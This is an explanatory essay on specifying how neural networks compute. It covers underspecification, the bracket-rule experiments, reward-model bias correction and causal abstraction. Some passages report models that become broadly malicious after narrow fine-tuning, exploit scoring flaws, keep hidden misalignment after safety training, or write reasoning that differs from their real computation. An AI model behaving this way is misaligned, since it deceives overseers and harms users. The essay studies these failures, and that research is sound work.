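# Specifying how a neural network computes, as well as what it outputs

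## Between writing a program and matching outputs

A developer can make a computer perform a task by writing a program that specifies every step. Alternatively, the developer can train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. The developer supplies example inputs with the desired outputs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs match. Training specifies only what the outputs should be on the examples, and the developer accepts whatever way of computing them the procedure finds.

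*Software 2.0* (Karpathy, 2017) describes writing code by hand and training a network as two ways of choosing from a space of possible programs. A programmer writing by hand picks out one point in that space, whereas someone training a network states a goal, such as fitting a dataset or winning at Go, sketches a rough skeleton of the program, and uses a search to fill in the rest. The drawback, in Karpathy's view, is that the resulting large network works well but it is very hard to tell how.

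Nine years later, Tom McGrath described what lies between these extremes in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Until recently, McGrath wrote, developers either had to know how to write the program by hand or be happy with any learned algorithm that gave the right outputs on the given inputs. He saw "a vast territory" between the two, a phrase credited to the mathematician Daniel Murfet, where a developer wants to specify more than the network's input-output behaviour but will settle for less than complete control.

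McGrath's further claim that this territory is unoccupied seems too strong, because the same essay names four existing methods that inspired Goodfire's work, and Karpathy's rough skeleton already restricts how a network can compute. But the description is useful because it identifies a kind of requirement that neither writing a program nor matching outputs handles well. An internal specification is a requirement on how a system computes its outputs, such as which quantities it tracks or where in the network it stores a skill. It can be as loose as "do not use the patient's postcode" or as strict as a full program.

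### What training adjusts

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using the network's weights, and passes on a new list. The numbers the layers compute are called activations. The weights are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit in one layer affects each unit in the next. They stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input. Most current language models are transformers, which are layered networks with a mechanism called attention that lets the computation at one position in a text draw on other positions.

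Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Write w for all the weights together, f_w(x) for the network's output on input x, and suppose there are N training examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with a wanted output yᵢ. The usual loss is an average:

L(w) = (1/N) · [ℓ(f_w(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f_w(x_N), y_N)]

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the wanted one. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient ∇L(w), which gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

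w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training repeats the step many times, usually estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

In reinforcement learning, the network produces an answer or a series of actions, and a person or a program scores the result instead of comparing it with a list of correct answers. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

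The loss above depends on the activations only through the final output f_w(x), so two networks with the same outputs on the training examples get the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. Behaviour-only training is training with an objective that depends only on the system's outputs. It includes reinforcement learning whenever the score depends only on outputs.

The layers between input and output do have structure, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of a network that processes images, in which early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns such as faces. Training produces these detectors without anyone programming them. Researchers call such things features, but use the word loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability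 Claims to Generalise* (2026) separates four uses: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an element of a dictionary that a second network learns from the activations, and a node in a circuit (a set of components that together carry out an identifiable step of computation). Here, "feature" has the broad sense of a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents in its activations, often as a direction, meaning that some fixed weighted sum of the activations goes up when the property is present and down when it is absent.

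A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read such a property from the activations, without changing the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens probes to thermometers in the hidden layers. A probe that works shows that the information is present at the layer it reads, but not that the network uses it.

### Functions and algorithms

A mathematical function assigns an output to each input. An algorithm is a procedure for computing that output, and one function can have many algorithms.

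Sorting is the textbook example of different procedures producing the same output. Given the list [4, 2, 3, 1], insertion sort takes one item at a time and puts it in its place among those already sorted, so the sorted part grows from [4] to [2, 4], then [2, 3, 4], and finally [1, 2, 3, 4]. Merge sort splits the list into single items, merges neighbours into the ordered pairs [2, 4] and [1, 3], and then merges the pairs. Both give the same result for every list, but on a thousand items in the worst order, insertion sort needs about 500,000 comparisons and merge sort about 10,000. Someone who sees only the inputs and the sorted lists, and can't time the sorting, cannot tell which procedure was used.

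Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, places algorithms between programs and functions. Many programs implement one algorithm, as when every student in a class codes merge sort slightly differently, and many algorithms compute one function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise definition of "the same algorithm" exists. For example, Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, while modern textbooks use division with remainder, which takes fewer steps. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm". Whether they count as the same algorithm depends on the purpose, since the number of steps matters to someone running the procedure on a slow machine but can be ignored by someone proving a theorem.

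In an internal specification, the requirement "the network must use algorithm A" is not definite until the developer says which aspects of A matter, such as the intermediate quantities or the order of the steps, and leaves the rest open.

### The bracket task

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, for example, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to read a string of opening and closing brackets and answer true or false. Two rules fit all of the training data.

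Equal-Count accepts a string if it contains as many opening as closing brackets, in any order. Nested accepts a string only if the brackets also pair up properly, as they must in an arithmetic expression. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Equal-Count requires o(n) = c(n). Nested also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that each closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to pair with. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) draw each string as a path that steps up for every opening bracket and down for every closing one. Both rules require the path to end at the height where it started, and Nested also requires that it never go below that height.

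| String | Height after each symbol | Equal-Count | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept |
| `()()` | 1, 0, 1, 0 | accept | accept |
| `(()` | 1, 2, 1 | reject | reject |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | reject | reject |
| `)(` | −1, 0 | accept | reject |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject |

Every string that satisfies Nested also satisfies Equal-Count, so the rules disagree only on strings whose counts match but whose order is wrong. Li and colleagues left these strings out of the training set. Half of its million examples satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither.

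The omission is larger than it may look. Of the sixteen strings of length four, ten have unequal counts, two are properly nested, and the rules give different answers on the remaining four. At length 20, a typical length in the dataset, 184,756 strings have equal counts and only 16,796 of them are nested, so the rules give different answers on ten out of every eleven strings with equal counts.

Suppose one network follows Equal-Count exactly and another follows Nested exactly, with equal confidence. They give the same answer on every training string, so their average loss is the same. Another million strings of the same kind would not separate them, since each would add the same term to both losses. This is an example of underspecification, where different solutions satisfy the training objective equally well. The solution a training run reaches depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever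 makes a learning process settle on one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Some of the networks that Li and colleagues trained followed Equal-Count, and others followed Nested.

Li and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 of the omitted strings to find out which rule it had learned. These strings are out-of-distribution, meaning that the training data contained none of their kind. A network that follows Nested rejects all of them, while one that follows Equal-Count accepts them all.

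Insertion sort and merge sort agree on every possible list, whereas Equal-Count and Nested are different functions that happen to agree on the training strings. Matching outputs on those strings can leave open both which function a network computes and how it computes it. For example, a network could check nesting by keeping a running height from left to right, or by repeatedly deleting adjacent pairs `()` until none remain and checking that the string is empty. Both procedures accept exactly the nested strings, so a developer who has ensured that the network computes Nested on every input still hasn't determined which procedure it uses.

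### Why anyone wants more control

The most immediate reason to specify how a network computes is reliability on new inputs. Li and colleagues note that AI models lack the stated tolerances that come with a well-understood instrument. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and therefore behave differently elsewhere. They conclude that testing alone cannot give enough assurance about widely deployed general-purpose systems. They want training to become engineering, with sufficient control over how the product behaves where people will use it, even if those conditions differ from training.

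The bracket task is easy to fix by adding `)(` to the training set, marked as false. This works because someone knows both candidate rules and can list the strings on which they differ. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, which raises a safety concern. If "be honest" and "say what the evaluator will approve" lead to the same answers throughout training, the loss cannot distinguish them, and the first input on which they differ may arrive after release.

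A third motive is inspection. If a network holds a known quantity in a known place, an auditor can check it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that there is growing concern at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their work without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

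Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objections that understanding the internal structure of networks is unnecessary for making them safe, and that the structure is too complicated for anyone to understand. They reply that people should not expect to use a powerful technology safely with only a shallow understanding of it. This is a reason to try to understand networks, but evidence that the attempt will succeed has to come from the methods themselves.

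### Where a developer can intervene

Wang and Murfet use an idealised account of training in which the architecture, the data and the prior determine the outcome. The prior is the weight each possible setting of the network has before any data arrive. There are more ways to influence an actual training run.

- The initial program. Training normally starts from random weights. A developer can instead write a short program, such as one that tracks the height of a bracket string, translate it into weights and start from there.
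- The architecture. The layout of the network limits what any setting of its weights can compute, so some properties can hold before training begins.
- The optimiser. Gradient descent has many variants, and the size of the steps or a penalty on large weights can affect which of several equally good solutions a run reaches.
- The data. Adding `)(` separates the bracket rules outright. A subtler option is to change the mix of strings on which the rules agree, which Wang and Murfet did to shift the rule that networks learn.
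- The gradients. A developer can control which parts of the network an example may change, or which part of its lesson gets through. McGrath's example is a text that does arithmetic in pirate-speak, from which a model learns both the arithmetic and the accent; simply deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails, McGrath warns, because training finds a way around it.
- The objective. The loss can include a term that depends on the activations, for example L(w) + λ · R(w), where R is the average reading of a probe for something unwanted and λ sets how much that reading counts.
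- The written reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before they answer, and a developer can check or reward those steps as well as the answer. The steps are themselves outputs, however, and a model can write one line of reasoning while its activations carry out another.

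## What outputs leave undetermined

In the bracket task, the examples don't fully determine the function, and the function doesn't determine the algorithm. More examples can narrow down the function, but they can't distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function.

### From examples to a function

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers on the bracket task. They varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads per layer and the strength of weight decay. An attention head is one unit of the attention mechanism, with its own weights, and weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. They trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, pairing each of five random settings of the initial weights with each of three random orderings of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in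 the training set.

The networks disagreed on the omitted strings, where the counts match but the order is wrong. Li and colleagues scored the networks by the Nested rule, so a network that rejects every omitted string gets 100%. One cluster of networks scored near zero, as Equal-Count predicts, and another scored high. Li and colleagues take the clustering as support for earlier claims that a network either follows a rule or doesn't, with little in between. Depth and weight decay influenced the outcome most. One-layer networks never learned Nested, while networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the random seed.

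On unfamiliar strings, a small third cluster of networks followed a rule that nobody had built into the experiment, accepting any string whose first symbol was an opening bracket. They cannot have used this heuristic on familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative training examples wrong and the networks answered those correctly. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic comes from a circuit left over from early in training, which the networks learned to suppress only on familiar inputs. Only one-layer networks trained without weight decay behaved this way, which is consistent with earlier work suggesting that weight decay prunes such circuits. Researchers who list candidate rules and test between them could therefore miss a rule that isn't on their list. At length 20 the heuristic rejects 55% of the omitted strings, and a tester considering only Equal-Count and Nested could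 easily mistake that score for guessing.

Li and colleagues found a similar split in 79 small language models that they trained to turn English statements into questions. A model can turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into the right question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because both are the same "does". The two rules give different results for "The dogs that do wait can bark", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Do the dogs that wait can bark?" Some models had learned to move the first auxiliary, and others the main clause's auxiliary.

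These are toy tasks, but the problem was already known in systems closer to practical use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) applied the idea of underspecification to whole training pipelines, from the data to the finished model. They counted models as equally good if the models performed about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

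D'Amour and colleagues distinguished underspecification from a better-known kind of failure. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious ones. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so any network that fitted those images as well as possible would use it, and all such networks would fail in the same way on unmarked skin. Underspecification should instead cause failures that differ between training runs. To test this, D'Amour and colleagues retrained models, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and gave them stress tests, which are inputs designed to check one requirement. The results varied in every application they tried: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. If good and bad models do equally well on held-out data, selecting a good one need not reduce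 accuracy.

In reinforcement learning, an agent's goal can be ambiguous in the same way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end therefore earned the same reward throughout training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as competently as before. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong objective.

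### Narrow training with broad effects

In the bracket task and the coin game, the ambiguity is limited to the subject of the training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent misalignment* that it can extend far beyond that subject. They took GPT-4o, a language model that already behaved acceptably, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small dataset) to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. The effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class.

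The fine-tuning examples contained no instructions for answering questions about topics such as boredom or politics. They were consistent with both "write insecure code and otherwise carry on as before" and "be malicious". Most people would probably have expected the model to learn the first.

The effect does not require training on code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and that others produced it with reinforcement learning in which models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. Jørgenvåg and colleagues found it even with rewards that had no harmful content. The effect can also be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned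 answers from zero to 40.7%.

Soligo and colleagues (also discussed in *Knowingly Wrong*) argue that training finds the broad solution because it is easier for the optimiser to reach than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternatives by varying the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run. They found no strong run that fitted the training data as well and behaved better on the broad questions. This suggests that the narrow solution is hard to reach by adjusting the schedule, though it may still exist.

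Testing for the effect has the same weakness as training against it. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that Dubiński and colleagues diluted the bad data with good data, or followed it with harmless fine-tuning. The models then looked fine on general tests but were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the original training examples. More generally, researchers have found that safety training can remove a hidden behaviour from the inputs it covers while leaving it in place elsewhere.

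### Scores on a fixed audit set

A proof from May 2026 limits what developers can certify with any fixed test set about one common kind of repair to reward models. These networks score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, and they are usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Reward models pick up biases, and a preference for long answers is typical. A developer can estimate how much the score depends on length and subtract that part. To check the repair, developers usually test the corrected reward model on an audit distribution, a fixed collection of prompts and answers.

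Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed that such a check cannot tell a successful repair from one that replaces the bias with another. The reason lies in what training does with the scores. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x before this training, and R(x, y) for the reward model's score. In the standard set-up, the best possible trained model gives answer y with probability proportional to

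π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The outcome thus depends on π₀ as well as on R. A score on a fixed audit set doesn't depend on π₀ at all.

A simplified case shows how removing a length bias can change a model's expressed confidence. Suppose the reward model adds g points per unit of length, and that length and expressed confidence are jointly normally distributed in the starting model's answers, with covariance c. Removing the length term then changes the trained model's average confidence by −c·g/β. This makes the model more confident if shorter answers tend to be more confident (c < 0), and has no effect on average confidence if length and confidence are unrelated (c = 0).

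Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases that differ only in the starting model. The reward model, the correction, the audit set and the true quality of every answer are the same in all four, so every possible audit score is also the same, even one that uses the true quality. Yet training with the corrected reward has a different result in each case. In the first, it improves the model without adding a bias. In the second, it improves the model but adds a new bias. In the third, it adds a new bias without any improvement. In the fourth, it lowers quality because the correction removed something useful.

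The theorem rules out certification, but it only shows that the four cases exist, so audit scores may still often be good evidence. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that it would suffice to compare the answers of models trained with and without the correction, measuring both true quality and the other biases. This comparison still tests outputs, taken from the distribution that training produces. It also requires a list of biases to measure, and a bias missing from the list can grow unnoticed.

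Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with increasing penalties on length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), and multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Runs without the penalty showed no such change. The researchers also found that none of 30 published works on correcting biases such as a preference for long answers reported enough information to certify success.

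### From a function to an algorithm

Suppose we know that a network computes Nested on every string, not only on the examples we have checked. Strings in the bracket task have at most 40 symbols, so there are about 2.2 trillion of them. A table could store the right answer for each string, and looking up an answer would compute Nested without counting or pairing brackets.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used such a table to argue against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. Block imagined a very large team listing all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types sentence A, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random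 and types its next sentence, B. When the questioner replies with C, the machine searches for conversations that begin A, B, C, and so on.

The machine responds sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block holds that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever reply beforehand. On this view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine Block calls psychologism.

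One objection is that, by this reasoning, any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. Block replies that a machine built with general methods for learning and solving problems would apply them to new cases itself, whereas the table only replays stored responses. Another objection is that Block has just given "intelligent" a new meaning. Block responds with the example of a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The play is brilliant, but nobody who learned the method would credit the player with it, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performance. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, disqualifies it from being intelligent.

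Nobody could build Block's machine, but two networks of ordinary size can also produce the same outputs and differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's response to every input on the grid. Every hidden unit also has a value at each point, so Kumar and colleagues could display each unit as a picture too.

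One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing parents from a page of 15 variations. Nobody was aiming for a skull, and the skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a face. Kumar and colleagues then gave a network with the same layout new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull, until the two images were effectively identical.

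The bred network's internal patterns are symmetric from the early layers on, and it has separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth. The copy's internal patterns are a patchwork, with no sign of the symmetry until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network might alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the copy, the single-weight changes that Kumar and colleagues tried distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They call the copy's organisation fractured, because it handles the two sides of the face separately, and entangled, because changing one feature also changes others.

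Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar faults, but the evidence is more indirect. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers, then got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right. The researchers acknowledge that we can't tell from its answers whether it has one adding procedure where GPT-3 had several, or several that all work.

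### When the function fixes the weights

A mathematical result about ReLU networks seems to point the other way. In these networks, each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number u, then outputs max(0, u). Some changes to the weights never affect the network's function. The developer can reorder the units in a layer, along with their connections. The developer can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, since max(0, 2u)/2 = max(0, u).

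Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved that for some networks these are the only such changes. Let the network have d₀ inputs, hidden layers of d₁, …, d_{L−1} units and one output, with

d₀ ≥ d₁ ≥ … ≥ d_{L−1} ≥ 2.

The layers may stay the same size or narrow, but never widen. For any bounded open region of inputs, there is at least one setting of the weights such that any other "general" network with the same layout and the same output at every point of the region has the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling. Almost all networks are general; the condition excludes degenerate cases such as two units that exactly cancel.

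The proof relies on the folds in a ReLU network's output, which is made of flat pieces and, with two inputs, resembles a folded sheet of paper. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on along a straight line, creating a fold whose position gives the unit's weights up to scale. Folds from later layers bend where they cross folds from earlier layers, which reveals the order of the layers. Phuong and Lampert construct a network whose folds cross often enough for an observer to recover the first layer, remove it and repeat the process on the next. In a network with few crossings, an observer may be unable to tell which layer a fold came from.

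Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, removed the restriction on widening layers. They showed that every layout with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings that can be identified from the function the network computes. They also found regions where the weights can't be identified, even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same function. The title's "most" therefore refers to layouts, and a particular trained network may or may not be identifiable.

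The theorem does not help with finite training data, because it assumes that two networks agree at every point of a continuous region, and training data can only establish agreement at N separate points. A network that follows Equal-Count and one that follows Nested agree on a million strings but compute different functions, so the theorem does not apply to them.

*Flat oceans* (2026) notes a partial exception from Stock and Gribonval (2023), who gave conditions under which finitely many outputs fix a ReLU network's weights up to rescaling. The result is local, meaning that it rules out only nearby alternative settings of the weights. A developer choosing between Equal-Count and Nested needs to rule out settings that may be far apart, and has only true-or-false labels, whereas the result uses the network's exact numerical outputs.

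Phuong and Lampert also caution that many more networks may agree approximately than exactly, and that the networks people train in practice may lack the well-connected folds that the proof needs. The skull networks are consistent with this, since they match on a grid of points, to the accuracy of a picture, and most of their units are not ReLUs. Even where the theorem applies, it compares only networks with the same layout, so it cannot exclude a lookup table or a deeper network that computes the same function in another way.

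### Would correct behaviour on every input be enough?

Kumar and colleagues themselves ask why it should matter how the network represents the skull's symmetry if the skull looks right. The general objection is that a system's internals would make no difference if it behaved correctly on every possible input.

This is useful in practice only if someone knows that the behaviour is correct on every input. For the bracket task, a large computer could conceivably check all 2.2 trillion short strings. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens, which is far too many to check. Developers can test only a minute fraction of these, so they need some reason to believe that the model will behave the same way on the rest.

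A network's internals can supply such a reason, which is the main reply to the objection. Li and colleagues tested a modest version of this. They used only familiar strings to look for attention heads that track where a string breaks the nesting rule. These heads attend mostly to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, or mostly to the other positions. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow Nested on the omitted strings. This was true of two-layer and three-layer networks separately, so depth alone doesn't explain it.

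The heads were more useful for predicting a network's rule than for explaining it. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of tracking head got worse at applying Nested to the omitted strings, as one would expect if the head helped. Networks with the other type got better, so those heads had been hindering the rule they predicted. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so testing only those strings would not have revealed either effect.

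On the bracket task, testing a few strings like `)(` would have shown more directly which rule a network had learned. Internal signs are most useful when nobody can write such strings, but Li and colleagues needed hundreds of networks and a known right answer to establish that their signs worked. It is much less clear whether similar signs exist for large models.

Now grant the objection its premise in full, and suppose an infallible authority certifies every output. It still doesn't follow that the internals make no difference, because the certificate covers the network with its present weights, and developers often train their models further. A tiny network is enough to show the problem. Let it compute f(x) = b · a · x with two weights, a and b. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both give f(x) = x for every input. Now take one gradient step to raise the output at x = 1 towards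 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.001:

| Starting weights | Weights after one step | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1.001, b = 1.001 | 1.002 |
| a = 10, b = 0.1 | a = 10.0001, b = 0.11 | 1.100 |

The networks computed the same function and differed only by a rescaling, a kind of difference that Phuong and Lampert disregard in their theorem. After the same training, they now behave differently.

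How much this matters in large models is an open question. Kumar and colleagues expect a fractured network to learn new things less well, because an improvement to one copy of a skill won't reach the others. Their experiments changed individual weights but did not retrain the networks on anything new. In more direct evidence, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on test questions, recorded before a narrow fine-tuning run, could be used to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But the activations also reflect what each question is about, so this does not show that two models with the same outputs would respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

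The objection succeeds for a system that nobody will modify or use on inputs outside the certified set, provided its speed and running costs are acceptable. A pocket calculator nearly meets these conditions. Block's table would meet them if the conversation stayed under an hour.

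## When a network counts as carrying out a given computation

Few systems meet the pocket calculator's conditions, so a developer may well want to require a particular internal computation and will then need a way to check for it. Suppose a network must compute (a+b)+c by adding a and b first. Its outputs cannot show whether it does, because a+(b+c) gives the same answers. Researchers instead change a value inside the network partway through a run, make the same change in the specified program, and compare the results.

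### Matching interventions

The standard framework for such comparisons is causal abstraction. It treats both the program and the network as sets of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by fixing a variable at 9 whatever the inputs are. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write L for the low-level system (here the network), H for the high-level program, and Run for the values of all the variables after a run. The program is an abstraction of the network if there is a map τ from network states to program states, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the program, such that

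τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result into the program's terms gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and running the program.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not determine where in the network each program variable is represented. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives every program variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups.

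Let the program store S = a+b and then output S+c. An interchange intervention takes the value of S from one run and puts it into another:

| Run | S | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Inputs (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Inputs (1, 2, 3), with S from the second run | 9 | 3 | 12 |

To test a network, a researcher picks the activations that supposedly hold S, records them on (4, 5, 6), and writes them over the corresponding activations during a run on (1, 2, 3). The output should change from 6 to 12. If it stays at 6, those activations made no difference. If it becomes 15, they probably carried c along with S.

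A single pair of inputs is weak evidence. This pair can't distinguish a network that stores S from one that stores T = b+c, because the second network would also output 12 if the researcher moved T (1+11 = 12). Replacing the second input with (4, 5, 9) distinguishes them, because moving S still gives 12 while moving T gives 15. Researchers therefore use many pairs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the network's output after the swap equals the program's output after the same swap.

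The same test could distinguish procedures in the bracket task. If a network checks nesting by keeping a running height, then replacing the height midway through `(())` with the height after `()` should make the network reject the string, because the two remaining closing brackets would take the height from 0 to −2.

The researcher still has to find the right activations. Training tends to spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger and two co-authors describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both "same" or both "different"). In earlier work, researchers could not match groups of its neurons to the variables of the obvious program, but they succeeded after rotating the axes of the activation space. The usual method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a rotation under which the interchanges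 work. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes many other interpretability methods in the same terms, including circuit analysis and activation steering.

### Reading a value and using it

A probe, by contrast, does not change the network's computation. Suppose a network takes inputs a, b and c and has a layer of two units, p = a+b+c and q = a+b−c. It outputs p and ignores q. A probe that calculates (p+q)/2 recovers a+b exactly on every input. Yet the network computes p as a single weighted sum of the three inputs, without forming a+b separately, and changing q does not affect the output.

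A probe can also do the computing itself. If a layer holds a, b and c in three units, a probe with weights 1, 1 and 0 will output a+b, even though the addition happens only in the probe. This risk is greater with more powerful probes.

Geiger and colleagues draw on the philosophy of representation to list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Probing tests only the first condition. An interchange intervention is meant to test the second, because replacing a value that later steps ignore cannot change the output. The third holds if, for example, a network sometimes miscalculates a+b and its final answer is wrong by the same amount.

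### The triviality argument

Philosophers have long faced a version of this problem. An early proposal was that a physical system implements a computation if its states can be paired with the computation's states so that the transitions match. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this makes implementation trivial, because almost any physical system would then implement almost any computation.

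Suppose a program goes through states A, B and A, while a rock warming in the sun goes through physical states r₁, r₂ and r₃. If we decide only afterwards which states to pair, we can pair r₁ and r₃ with A, and r₂ with B, and the rock's history will match the program's.

David Chalmers replied that matching one history is not enough for implementation. It must also be true that the system would have gone through the corresponding states if it had started differently. If the program's state has several components, each must correspond to a separate part of the system, and the causal relations between the parts must mirror the program's. The rock does not qualify because the arbitrary pairing is based only on what the rock did and need not hold under other conditions.

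Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise, and interchange interventions test the counterfactuals directly. But someone still has to choose the map from network states to program variables, and the triviality problem returns if that choice is unrestricted.

### Any program in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, with no limits on the map, any network that solves a task is abstracted by any program for that task. Their theorem covers interventions that use values arising from actual inputs, which are the ones researchers normally test. It makes five assumptions:

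- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input, so different inputs never produce the same activations.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to fit the program's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if a layer's activations still determine the whole input, a complicated enough map can recover the input, compute any variable the program calls for, and select activations that lead to the output the program would give. Causal abstraction as defined above sets no limit on how complicated the map can be. The assumptions are idealised, though Sutter and colleagues argue that most of them hold approximately in practice. They also prove that the second assumption holds with probability one for transformers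 with random initial weights and exact arithmetic.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because the maps also worked on networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name Juana as the recipient. The candidate program has one intermediate variable, for whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but a non-linear map reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights.

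An untrained model has no procedure for finding the recipient, so the map, itself a trained network with up to eight layers, must have supplied the computation. This resembles the earlier problem with powerful probes. Rotations gave more sensible results, and in the 410-million-parameter model their accuracy rose during training roughly in line with the model's own performance.

Unrestricted maps are a problem for prohibitions as well as requirements. Suppose a developer prohibits a medical model from inferring a patient's ethnicity to reach a diagnosis. If some program reaches the same diagnoses by inferring ethnicity, then by the theorem there is a map under which the model appears to do so too, even if it doesn't.

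### Several explanations at once

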